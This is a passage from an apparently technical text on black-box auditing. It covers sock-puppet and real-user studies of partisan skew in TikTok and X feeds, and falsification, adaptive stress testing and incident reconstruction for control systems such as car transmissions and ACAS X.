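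More lifelike accounts are harder to compare. For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), researchers ran 120 accounts on X during the US presidential election. Thirty followed left-leaning sources, 30 right-leaning ones, 30 a balance of both, and 30 nobody. The accounts followed only media, political figures and similar entities, because the sports teams and musicians that real people follow would have made the groups harder to compare. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, acknowledges a similar limitation, since each of its accounts had a single interest and real teenagers have several. It recommends using longer-running accounts, because a recommender may treat a new user differently from one it has data on.

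A newer approach has a language model operate the account. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) builds personas from survey data and compares versions of the same persona that differ in one attribute. The paper argues that this comparison cancels out biases in the model's behavior, but that holds only if the biases affect both versions equally. For example, if the model tends to linger on long videos and this changes an older persona's feed more than a younger one's, the comparison will still include that difference.

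Accounts also need a control group that runs at the same time. Suppose political videos rise from 10% to 18% of the feed on accounts that have read partisan news, and from 10% to 15% on accounts that have not. The effect of the reading is (18 − 10) − (15 − 10), or three percentage points. A before-and-after comparison of only the accounts that read partisan news would give eight.

Videos shown to the same account are not independent pieces of evidence, since they all reflect one history. Suppose 40 accounts record 250 videos each, and the correlation between videos on the same account is 0.05. The 10,000 videos then contain only as much information as

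10,000 / (1 + 249 × 0.05) = 743

independent ones. It is safest to calculate one figure for each account and compare the accounts, and running more accounts helps far more than recording each for longer.

### The TikTok election audit

Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, tested whether TikTok's For You feed treated new Democratic and Republican users alike. TikTok suits this question because the feed plays one recommended video after another, so users have little say in what comes next. The team's preprint, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), describes the procedure:

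1. Every week for 27 weeks, the researchers created 21 new accounts on factory-reset phones. In each of New York, Texas and Georgia, they trained three accounts as Democrats and three as Republicans. Three more accounts in Georgia had no training. False GPS positions and private servers made the phones appear to be in the right state.
2. Each trained account watched up to 50 recent videos from each of eight partisan channels, or up to 400 in total, for a minute each. The researchers had paired Democratic and Republican channels with similar numbers of followers and likes.
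3. Over six days, each account opened the For You feed and watched ten videos an hour, for up to ten seconds each.
4. The researchers matched each Democratic account with a Republican one from the same state and week. If one had seen 900 videos and the other 700, they used the first 700 from each. They dropped pairs with fewer than 150 videos each.

Of 567 runs, 323 met the criteria. TikTok detected and suspended some accounts, and others lost their internet connection. The Texas phones were offline in late July and August while nobody was available to fix them, so the audit has no Texas data from the weeks after Joe Biden left the race.

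The remaining accounts received more than 280,000 recommendations. The researchers labeled them using English transcripts, which were available for only 22.8% of the distinct videos. Three language models classified each transcript as political or not and, if it was political, by which party it supported or attacked. The researchers used the majority label. They then had three political science students label 500 transcripts, and the models' label for partisan stance matched the students' majority label 95.7% of the time. The models' F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrongly assigned labels, was lower at 0.78, probably because they did worse on some of the rarer stances.

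In the published results, Republican-trained accounts received about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than Democratic-trained accounts did. Democratic-trained accounts received about 7.5% more content favouring the other side, most of it attacks on Democrats. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team's own account, reports that anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of the videos shown to Democratic accounts, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of those shown to Republican accounts. The opposing videos were concentrated in immigration, crime and foreign policy for Democratic accounts, and in abortion for Republican accounts. The same team had earlier found a left-leaning skew in YouTube's political recommendations in the US, so its methods do not always find a skew towards the same party.

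### Could popularity explain the gap?

A recommender that simply showed people popular videos might also produce a partisan gap if one side's videos were more popular. To test this, Ibrahim and colleagues needed a null model, a simple model of what the feed would look like without the suspected effect. Theirs draws videos at random, with the chance of drawing video i proportional to some measure of its engagement, w:

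P(i) = wᵢ / Σ wⱼ

Suppose the pool contains 60 Republican-aligned videos with an average of 1,000 likes and 40 Democratic-aligned videos with an average of 2,000. If the feed showed videos in proportion to their likes, Republican-aligned videos would make up 60,000 / 140,000 of it, or 43%. The expected skew, which is the Republican share minus the Democratic share, would be −0.14. Likes alone would therefore not explain a real feed with a skew of +0.2, even though the number of videos on each side would.

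The researchers built 16 versions of this model, using measures such as likes, comments, shares and followers, alone or combined. They ran each version without adjusting for a video's age and with two penalties for older videos, for a total of 48 models. The observed Republican skew was larger than any of the models predicted. In the preprint, most of the models predicted a Democratic skew.

All 48 models share some weaknesses. They use public statistics, while TikTok also has data such as how long people watch. They predict general popularity rather than what a particular user will watch, which is what a recommender tries to predict. Any such model also needs a list of the videos the platform could have shown, but an outsider mostly knows the ones it did show.

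The preprint tries to limit the first problem by calculating how strong a hidden measure would need to be to explain the whole gap. It would have to favour Republican videos 9.4 times as strongly as the best combination of the four public measures on which they did better. The researchers think such a measure is unlikely to exist. But nobody outside TikTok knows how far apart the two sides are on watch time, so the figure doesn't show that a difference that large is improbable.

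They also considered whether Democrats engage with Republican videos more than the reverse, which would give TikTok a reason to show Democrats more of those videos. They found no such pattern in a sample of comments. People who watch a video to the end without commenting would not appear in this test.

### What the TikTok audit leaves unexplained

The Democratic channels used to train the accounts more often belonged to officeholders, and the Republican ones to independent creators. Watching speeches by members of Congress may lead the recommender to show an account more videos about government, while watching a combative commentator may lead it to show more political fights. The feeds could then differ even if TikTok's system treated both parties alike. An audit could test this by training some accounts on officeholders from both parties and others on independent creators from both.

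The channels were also unevenly matched by popularity. On the researchers' combined measure of followers and likes, the closest pair differed by about 4,000 and the furthest by 13.5 million. Republican accounts also watched fewer training videos, an average of about 310 to 320 compared with 340 to 380 for Democratic accounts, because some Republican channels had published fewer than 50 videos. The researchers adjusted for this, and less training should in any case have made the Republican feeds less partisan.

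The missing transcripts are also a source of doubt, because a video that makes its point with a caption over music may have no transcript. The preprint reports that a large sample of videos without transcripts had a similar partisan mix, which makes a serious distortion less likely. However, messages in other languages are still missing.

Even if the measured gap is accurate, it could come from the design of the algorithm, from the way the algorithm responds to the videos and users on the platform, or from both. In interviews for *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds* (Dolan, 2026), members of the team said that they had documented outcomes and exposure, not intent or persuasion. They also said that their accounts represent new users, who may see different videos from people with years of history on the platform.

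The researchers surveyed 1,008 US TikTok users to see whether they had noticed anything similar. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report seeing positive content, pro-Trump content and content from their own side. This fits the audit but only weakly confirms it, because the survey questions, as given in the preprint, were about changes over the past year, whereas the audit compared the two groups' feeds directly. When asked whether their whole feed had shifted towards either party, Republicans and Democrats did not differ significantly in their answers.

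### Checking that the training worked

An account that watches 400 Democratic videos tests how the recommender treats Democrats only if the recommender responds to those videos. Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether it did by comparing trained accounts with untrained accounts in Georgia. Both kinds of trained account received more content from their own side than the untrained accounts, and more political content throughout the six days. The difference was much clearer for Republican accounts, with a t statistic (the difference divided by its standard error) of 13.2, compared with 4.7 for Democratic accounts. The recommender may have favoured Republican content, or the Democratic training may have been weaker, and comparing groups cannot distinguish between these explanations.

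Yan and Wu (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, checked each account individually. In a pilot, their accounts passively watched large numbers of partisan election videos, but this did not produce meaningful political personalisation. They therefore had each account search for channels such as Fox News or MSNBC and watch ten videos from each, covering five channels a day for three days. They avoided follows and likes, which might have been stronger signals, so as not to inflate the channels' public counts.

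They then requested each account's upcoming recommendations directly from TikTok's servers without playing them, so that the check would not train the account further. An account passed if more than 35% of the recommended videos were political and more of them leaned toward its own side than the other. Accounts that failed could get up to two extra days of training, and 17 of the 20 eventually passed. On the nine left-leaning accounts, an average of 45% of recommendations leaned left and 5% right. On the eight right-leaning accounts, 41% leaned right and 6% left.

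The election audit's trained accounts did get different feeds from the untrained ones, so the failed pilot does not prove that they lacked personalisation. Yan and Wu used TikTok's website in 2025, while the election audit used the phone app in 2024. Kaplan and colleagues also filled a feed in the app with cooking videos through watching alone, but their accounts skipped everything else, which may be a clearer signal than watching a series of videos on one subject. The pilot is a good reason to test the training for each new audit instead of assuming it works.

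Yan and Wu's rule of excluding accounts whose feeds had not become partisan enough would have distorted the election audit's results, because the audit measured how partisan feeds became. Yan and Wu could safely exclude such accounts because they selected accounts by their video feeds and then measured the comments.

Their 17 accounts and five untrained ones opened 65 politically neutral videos about the 2024 election. All the accounts saw nearly the same comments, but sometimes in a different order. To find out whether politics explained the order, Yan and Wu measured how much the lists differed between every pair of accounts and ranked the pairs from most similar to least similar. They then calculated

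R = (r_B − r_W) / (N(N − 1) / 4)

where N is the number of accounts, r_B is the average rank of pairs from different political groups and r_W the average rank of pairs from the same group. With 17 accounts, if r_B is 80 and r_W is 55.6, R is 24.4 / 68, or 0.36. If politics made no difference, R would be close to zero. Their null model was a random reshuffling of the lists among the groups, repeated 1,000 times, to see how large R could become by chance.

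For most videos, R was close to zero, but for more than a quarter it exceeded 0.25. This doesn't show whether people see comments they agree with. The researchers could examine that question on only five videos, all from the broadcaster C-SPAN. On some of them, right-leaning accounts saw more right-leaning comments near the top, while left-leaning comments showed no consistent pattern.

Kaplan and colleagues developed a third way to control an account's history, by copying it from another account. They recorded the messages that the TikTok app sends to report which videos an account has watched, then sent equivalent messages on behalf of a new account that had watched nothing. To check the method, they copied one cooking account four times and fetched the next 200 recommendations for each account without playing them. The copies' share of cooking videos was statistically indistinguishable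 from the original's and well above that of three accounts with no history.

With copying, two accounts can have the same past and differ in one action, which is closer to the matched pairs that investigators use for loan files. After training, for example, marking cooking videos as "Not Interested" reduced them to 4.75% of the feed, compared with 16% for skipping them. When an account that had been skipping a topic began watching it again, the topic usually returned, in all five runs for cooking, four of five for fitness and two of five for sports betting. The technique can copy what an account watched in its feed but not its searches, and it depends on undocumented parts of the app that TikTok can change.

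### Recording what real users see

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the feeds of real users. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users of X to install a browser extension that collected their Following feed, which shows posts from accounts they chose, and their For You feed, which the algorithm selects. The participants also completed a standard psychological questionnaire covering 19 values, such as tolerance and dominance. The researchers scored the posts on the same values and compared the scores with each person's answers.

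Posts from followed accounts tended to reflect the user's values. But the posts the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with them, according to passages from the paper quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The researchers traced this to replies. People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but often replied to things they did not. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, yet the algorithm seemed to give them extra weight. The pattern was stronger among Democrats. Epstein told 404 Media that this might be because X has more right-wing content or because Democrats reply more to posts they dislike.

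The study was observational, so it could not prove that replies caused the mismatch. Some support came later from Nikita Bier, whom Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* calls X's former head of product. On 18 August 2026, he posted that the finding was "no longer true". He wrote that the reply predictor, which estimates whether a user will reply, had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait. The company had known that angry replies were bringing people more ragebait. In July, it had increased the predictor's weight 15-fold for posts by friends, which he said had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

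Bier's explanation of the past is useful evidence because it goes against the company's interest and matches what the researchers had inferred from outside. The claim about the improvement has less support because the post gave no data and the researchers had collected their feeds almost two years before the change. Repeating the browser-extension study would be one way to test that claim.

Most studies of real feeds compare the algorithm's selection with posts from followed accounts, often in chronological order. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* made this comparison on Twitter and found that the algorithm amplified emotional posts hostile to the other political side, and that users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected. However, the 2023 version warns that controlling for whom a user follows does not fully separate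 the user's deliberate choices from automatic reactions. For example, the algorithm may show someone angry posts because that person keeps clicking on them.

### Experiments without the platform's help

A randomised experiment can show how a feed affects people, and outsiders can run one if the platform lets users change a setting. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users to one or the other and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks. The 4,965 people who completed the study answered questions about their political views before and after. About 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among the smaller group whose feed use could be checked through a browser extension, the figure was 89%.

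Some participants had been using the chronological feed and others the algorithmic one, so the experiment tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. The table gives the effects in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on their original feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
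| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects in the first column were statistically significant, and none in the second were. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side. These figures compare people by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they kept to it. Estimates for those who said they had complied were very similar.

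The browser extension helped explain the shift by recording the first 100 posts in both feeds for several hundred participants. Conservative posts were 2.9 points more common in the algorithmic feed and liberal posts 1.0 point more common, while posts from news organisations were 15.5 points less common.

Switching the algorithm off may have had no effect because people kept following the accounts it had led them to. After the experiment, people who had switched to the algorithm had chronological feeds with 9.0 points more posts from conservative accounts than people who had never switched. If the algorithm has already influenced whom people follow, the chronological feed contains part of its effect, so comparing that feed with the algorithmic one will understate the algorithm's influence.

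The same mechanism might explain why a large study run with Meta's cooperation in 2020 found no political effects from switching off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram. The X users, however, had chosen their original feed. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated, and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but the groups may also have differed in ways the researchers did not measure.

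Outsiders can also create a setting the platform does not offer. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), a browser extension reordered X users' feeds for a week, moving posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes up or down. People who saw more of these posts felt colder towards the other party. This experiment measured the effect of an alternative ranking, while Gauthier and colleagues tested the one X was using at the time.

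### When test accounts and real users agree

Studies of test accounts and of real users have produced similar findings about which user actions affect recommendations. Yan and Wu describe an audit by Boeker and Urman (2022) in which following other accounts influenced TikTok feeds more than liking or watching did. Zannettou and colleagues (2024) analysed data donated by 347 TikTok users and found that follows and likes made these users' feeds more uniform.

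The two methods also gave partly similar results for partisan feeds on X. The left- and right-leaning test accounts of 2024 saw mainly content from their own side, and so did the real users whose feeds Gauthier and colleagues recorded in 2023. Conservative posts made up only 9.3% of the political content in Democrats' algorithmic feeds. The amounts of own-side content can't be compared between the two methods, because the test accounts followed almost only politics and news.

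Studies have reached different results about how people come to see extreme content. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an influential 2020 study that followed YouTube's recommendations to trace possible routes to far-right videos. Later studies found that real users often reached extreme channels through links on other sites or their own subscriptions. Both findings can be true, because few users may follow the routes that recommendations make possible.

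A comparison can also depend on how an audit simulates human choice. *Rabble-Rousers* summarises an audit of Twitter's friend recommendations in which some automated accounts followed the platform's suggestions and others chose partly at random. The accounts that ignored the suggestions ended up with more uniform networks. This suggests that the algorithm added variety only if the random choices resembled those of real people. *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (2024), an audit of the same recommender, therefore paired its automated accounts with comparable existing accounts.

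Sock puppets are better suited to finding out how a recommender responds to a given action than to estimating what the average user sees, which also depends on how often people take that action. Investigators could combine sock puppets with data from real users by copying a volunteer's viewing history to several new accounts and changing one action on each.

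## Investigating control systems

Like a recommender, a controller changes its own later inputs, but it does so by moving a vehicle or machine, often many times a second, rather than by influencing a user's choices. Each piece of evidence is therefore a whole run, made up of the starting conditions, outside disturbances such as wind or other traffic, and the sequence of readings and actions.

Investigators do most test runs in a simulator, because crashing real vehicles is dangerous and expensive. This requires only black-box access to the controller. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that combine compiled components from several companies, so that each company can keep its algorithms secret.

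An investigator can change the income in a loan file, but cannot write a valid sequence of camera images for a self-driving car in advance, because each image depends on where the car has driven. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the environment as the input. The investigator moves an obstacle, for example, and the simulator computes what the camera would record.

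### Turning a requirement into a number

Falsification is a search for a run in which the system breaks a stated requirement. Investigators usually write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time. Software can then calculate a robustness value for any run. The value is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it broke it, and its size is the margin.

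| Part of the requirement | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| Speed is at most 120 at a given moment | 120 minus the speed |
| Not A | The value of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | The smaller of the two values |
| A or B | The larger of the two values |
| Always A, between times a and b | The smallest value of A in that period |
| Eventually A, between times a and b | The largest value of A in that period |

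Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a standard example, a simulated car with an automatic transmission. The car starts at rest, and its speed must stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. The robustness value is

ρ = min (120 − speed(t)) for 0 ≤ t ≤ 20

which equals 120 minus the peak speed in that period. The tester controls the car through seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spaced evenly over 50 seconds, and the simulator fills in the values between them. The search therefore runs over ten numbers. Trying only five values for each would take almost ten million runs.

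In one run, the throttle is fully open for the first three settings and closed for the rest, with no braking. The speed peaks at 119.6 within the 20 seconds, which gives a robustness value of about +0.4. The car passes 120 shortly afterwards, when the requirement no longer applies. In another run, the throttle stays fully open throughout, the speed reaches 120.2 at 20 seconds, and the value is about −0.2. This run is a counterexample, proof that the simulated car can break the requirement.

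A robustness value does not measure harm, and it can be misleading when a requirement combines different units. Under another requirement for the same car, if the engine stays at or below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the speed must stay at or below 35 for the first four seconds. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so the robustness value is the larger of the two parts' values. Suppose the engine peaks at 3,400 and the early speed at 33. The engine part contributes 400 and the speed part 2, so the robustness value is 400. A slightly higher early speed would bring the car closer to the limit of 35 but would not change the robustness value.

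### How the search works

Random runs may never find a rare failure. Most falsification tools therefore use earlier robustness values to choose the next run, just as an adaptive audit uses earlier answers. The main approaches differ in what they learn from each run.

| Approach | How it chooses the next run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct search, including evolutionary methods | Varies inputs that gave low robustness values | Gets little guidance where the value stays flat |
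| Bayesian optimisation | Fits a statistical model of how robustness depends on the inputs, then picks a promising point | Relies on assumptions about smoothness and copes badly with many inputs |
| Surrogate of the system | Learns to imitate the system's movement and searches the imitation | May find failures that the real system does not have |
| Tree search and planning | Builds runs step by step and branches from promising ones | Suits "never do this" better than "eventually do that" |

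*Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) describes a method that uses a surrogate for the system. The method fits a neural network to the recorded runs, converts it into explicit equations and calculates the input that should produce the lowest robustness value. It then tries that input on the original system. If the system still meets the requirement, the method adds the new run to the training data and repeats the process. On benchmarks from the 2024 ARCH competition, it needed orders of magnitude fewer runs than methods that do not model the system's movement.

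A poor surrogate does less harm in falsification than in explanation. If a surrogate misrepresents a lender's rule, the investigator may report the wrong reason for a refusal. In falsification, a poor surrogate wastes test runs, but the investigator checks each apparent counterexample on the original system, which rules out false ones.

### The 2026 competition

The annual ARCH competition compares falsification tools on shared simulated systems, including an automatic transmission, a line of five cars and a pacemaker. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, which had eight entrants. Each team ran its tool ten times on each requirement it attempted, with a limit of 1,500 simulations per attempt. Teams could choose the shape of the input signals in one version of the contest, while the organisers fixed it in the other.

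With fixed input shapes, random testing never broke the 120 speed limit in ten attempts. CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), broke it every time, after an average of 31 simulations. GLLMPro, which uses a language model to suggest inputs, broke it on the first simulation every time. But to break the requirement that the gearbox stay in fourth gear for at least 2.5 seconds after entering it, GLLMPro needed an average of 161 simulations and random testing only 48. The organisers declared no winner because no tool had a definitive advantage over all the others.

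The teams ran the experiments on their own computers and submitted the inputs that caused failures. An organiser then checked whether each input was within the permitted range, whether it broke the requirement and whether the reported robustness value matched that verdict. Some counterexamples failed these checks. The tool FalCAuN examines signals only at separate moments, so it can miss an event between them and report that it never happened. In another case, a team kept the throttle just below a forbidden value of 61.2 degrees, but exporting the data rounded it to exactly 61.2 and the checker rejected the run. Investigators should keep the original numbers at full precision and the simulator settings.

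### What a language model gains from signal names

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested a similar tool. After each simulation, their program gives a language model the robustness value, some of the output signals and the moment when the margin was smallest, and the model proposes one new input. They compared the tool with the best ones from the 2025 competition, ranking them all by how often they found a failure and then by how few simulations they needed. Their tool came first on 14 of 21 requirements, including two ties. On six requirements, it found a failure on the first simulation in all ten attempts.

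Before it has any results to learn from, a numerical method can find a good input only by luck, whereas a language model can use the input names and the text of the requirement. In one recorded example, a smaller open model reasoned about the speed limit and concluded that it needed high throttle and low brake. To measure the effect, the researchers first gave another small model only numbered inputs and robustness values. It failed in one of ten attempts and needed an average of 25.2 simulations in the others. When they added the names "throttle", "brake" and "speed" and the text of the requirement, it succeeded every time and needed an average of 1.4. The test does not separate the effect of the names from that of the requirement.

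The method is still architecture-independent, since knowing that an input is called "throttle" reveals nothing about how the controller works inside. But it does use the signals' names, and an investigator with unlabelled signals would lose most of the advantage. The transmission benchmark has also been public for about a decade, so it may have been in the model's training data.

A search can fail even when it uses good information about the system. The ATheNA team, another 2026 entrant, reverse-engineered the simulated systems and set their tool to favour high throttle and low braking, but it never found inputs that broke the speed limit, possibly because doing so requires almost full throttle throughout the 20 seconds. A numerical search rarely tries such an extreme combination, whereas a language model can propose exactly 100 for every throttle setting.

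The language model did badly where the names were uninformative. On a neural-network controller for a levitating magnet, it succeeded in one attempt out of ten, while random testing succeeded in all ten after an average of 39 simulations. To save money, the researchers limited their own tool to 100 simulations per attempt, compared with 1,500 for the others, so its success rate might have been higher with the same limit.

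### Searching for the most likely failure

Some failures tell an investigator very little. If another car swerves into your lane at the last moment, no controller can avoid the collision. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore look for the most likely run that ends in failure. Let xₜ be the disturbance at step t, such as a gust of wind or a turn by another aircraft, and sₜ the situation at that point. The method looks for the disturbances that maximise

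p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …

among all runs that end in failure. Suppose one collision requires three slightly unusual turns, each with a probability of 0.1, and another requires one extreme turn with a probability of 0.0001 and two ordinary ones with a probability of 0.8. The products are 0.001 and 0.000064, so the first collision is about 16 times as likely.

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to find likely runs that end in failure. The learner chooses the disturbances and, at each step, receives the logarithm of the chosen disturbance's probability as a reward. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so likely runs score higher. A run that ends in failure receives a bonus, and one that ends safely receives a penalty based on how far it was from failing. This penalty guides the search before it has found any failures.

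Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They simulated encounters involving two or three aircraft and searched for one type of failure, a near mid-air collision, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

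The researchers received the collision-avoidance software as a compiled program with hidden internal states, so they could not save a promising situation and return to it directly. Their solution was to control the random numbers instead:

1. At each step, the search picks a seed, which fixes all the simulator's random choices for that step.
2. The simulator moves forward and returns the probability of what happened, whether a near collision occurred and how close the aircraft came.
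3. The search builds a tree of seed sequences, spending more time on branches that have scored well while still trying new ones.
4. To return to an earlier situation, it restarts the simulator and replays the same seeds.

The result is a list of seeds that anyone with the same simulator can use to reproduce the near collision exactly. This avoids the problem of replaying a commercial language model, where an outsider cannot control all the sources of randomness.

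Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X alongside its predecessor, TCAS, and searched for likely encounters in which only ACAS X failed. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that TCAS follows a large set of if-then rules, while ACAS X looks up a score for each possible manoeuvre in a table that engineers calculated in advance. The researchers could compare the two systems without examining the rules or the table. An investigator could use the same method to look for failures that appeared after a software update.

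The estimated likelihood of a failure depends on the probabilities in the simulator. Katz and colleagues describe models of aircraft encounters based on nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. For new kinds of aircraft, there may be too little data, so modellers have to rely on expert judgement. If they underestimate how often pilots ignore an instruction, the search will rank failures involving disobedience too low.

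Sitorus and colleagues have adapted the method to ships. Their learner steers several other vessels towards the ship under test, and its reward discourages abrupt course changes that real crews would be unlikely to make. It keeps a memory of earlier observations because the compiled components reveal only part of the situation. The researchers report that the trained learner also worked on another version of the collision-avoidance system, so an investigator might not have to start again after each update.

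### How often failures occur

A single counterexample shows that failure is possible, and adaptive stress testing finds a relatively likely failure. Neither gives the overall probability of failure, which is the combined probability of all failing runs. Thousands of unlikely failing runs may together contribute more to that total than the most likely one.

The competition illustrates how far apart these quantities can be. A tool called Part-X broke the 120 speed limit in all ten attempts, after an average of 35 simulations. Yet it estimated, with 95% confidence, that no more than 0.07% of the possible inputs would do so. Random testing points the same way. If its ten attempts used all 15,000 simulations and none failed, the 95% upper limit for the failing share of its inputs is

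1 − 0.05^(1/15,000) = 0.0002

or 0.02%. An investigator who quoted only Part-X's ten successes out of ten would make a rare event seem common.

Even a reliable estimate of this share would not show how often real cars exceed the limit, because drivers do not choose throttle and brake settings at random. Some hold the throttle fully open when joining a motorway, for example. To estimate that frequency, the investigator also needs a model of how people drive.

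Estimates that a system never fails deserve particular suspicion. When teams could choose their input shapes, Part-X found no violations of a requirement for a steam condenser and gave an upper limit of zero for the share of inputs that violate it. No other 2026 entrant found a violation. But FReaK, which did not enter that year, had found violations in all ten attempts in 2025, after an average of 45 simulations. FReaK may have used input shapes that Part-X did not consider. On a requirement for the line of five cars, however, Part-X gave an upper limit of zero even though it had found violations itself in nine of ten attempts.

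For rare failures, simple random simulation becomes very expensive. If one encounter in a million ends in a collision, estimating that rate to within 20% takes about 96 million simulations. Importance sampling reduces the number by simulating dangerous situations more often than they really occur and giving each one less weight. The weight is

w = p / q

where p is the real probability of the situation and q is its probability in the test. Suppose a dangerous manoeuvre occurs in one of every 10,000 real encounters, but the investigator includes it in half the simulations. Each run with the manoeuvre then has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. If 300 of 1,000 simulations fail, all of them with the manoeuvre, the estimated failure rate is 300 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or six in 100,000 encounters. This figure is only as good as the estimate of how often the manoeuvre really occurs.

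### Reconstructing a real incident

After a crash, the investigator already has a failure and needs to find its cause. Detailed records may explain much of it before anyone runs a simulation. In the 2018 Uber crash, the National Transportation Safety Board established facts that video alone could not have revealed. The software had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but it kept changing its classification of her, and after each change it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path.

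A simulation can then test what would have prevented the crash. The work has five steps:

1. Put all the logs on a single clock.
2. Calculate the safety margin throughout the recorded run and find when it was smallest.
3. Feed the recorded sensor readings to the same version of the controller and check that it gives the recorded commands. Once a command differs, the later readings no longer match what the controller would have received.
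4. Recreate the scene in a simulator and confirm that it reproduces the recorded run.
5. Change one thing, such as the moment of braking, and run the simulation again.

Small errors in the first step can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second is 25 metres from an obstacle, takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It needs

15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 6) = 26.25 metres

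to stop, so it hits the obstacle. With a delay of 0.4 seconds, it would need 24.75 metres and would stop just in time. If the camera and brake logs disagree by a tenth of a second, the investigator cannot tell whether the recorded reaction made the crash unavoidable. It is better to repeat the simulation across the whole range of plausible values and report how many of those runs end in a crash.

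Other people in the scene are another source of error. A simulator can replay a second car's recorded path, but that car's driver might have driven differently if the first car had braked earlier. Human behaviour was decisive in the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany. Katz and colleagues note that the pilots of one aircraft followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with TCAS's advice. Simulations in which pilots always obey TCAS could not have reproduced this.

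### Explaining a sequence of actions

LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals can all be applied to a single command, but explaining one command is different from explaining the outcome. These methods might show that a car braked because of its distance from an obstacle. They cannot explain why the car was there or travelling so fast, because earlier commands had determined both.

An investigator can explain the outcome by changing an earlier action and simulating everything that follows. In the braking example, reacting 0.1 seconds sooner would have prevented the crash. Driving at 14 metres per second would also have prevented it, since the car would then have needed only 23.3 metres to stop. Because either change alone would have been enough, Shapley values would give each half the credit. An attribution method applied only at the moment of braking would miss the earlier choice of speed.

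Investigators can often test every action separately, but testing every combination is impractical. A 20-second run with ten commands a second has 200 actions and 19,900 pairs. Investigators can reduce the number of tests by grouping actions into phases, such as approaching, detecting and braking. They should also use the same random seeds before and after each change, so that they don't mistake a different gust of wind for an effect of the controller.

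Robustness values are a starting point for this work because they identify the moment when the margin was smallest. In the transmission example, that moment was 20 seconds, when the car reached its highest speed within the limit's time window, but the cause was the open throttle beforehand. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use the moment of smallest margin to guide their search, and they describe identifying the responsible inputs as harder. CRLFal goes further by scoring how much the behaviour at each step contributed to breaking the requirement. However, it uses those scores to train a search, and finding failures quickly does not prove that the scores assign blame correctly.

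An explanation of this kind also depends on the simulator's accuracy. If the simulated brakes are stronger than the real ones, the simulation may wrongly show that earlier braking would have prevented a crash, when the crash was unavoidable even with earlier braking.

### Whether simulated failures recur

A failure in one simulator often does not appear in another. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared simple and detailed simulators using two automated driving systems. The simple simulators gave the systems exact information about nearby objects or used simplified physics, while the detailed ones modelled vehicles and their surroundings more realistically. The researchers ran 592 scenarios in both types.

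In 78.5% of scenarios for one system and 62.3% for the other, the simulators agreed on whether the system had failed. Nearly all the agreement was on safe runs. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of the scenarios, or about ten. When they disagreed, the detailed simulator had usually reported a failure that the simple one missed. The researchers chose some scenarios by searching for failures, so these percentages do not describe ordinary driving.

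The choice of simulator also greatly affected the search. In a scenario where a slower car cuts in front, searches using only the simple simulator ran about 612 tests each and found no failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. Searches using only the detailed simulator ran about 320 tests each and found 129 failures on average. Safe results from the simple simulator were also unreliable. When the researchers reran a sample of these tests in the detailed simulator, 20% failed in an emergency-braking scenario and 16% in a motorway scenario.

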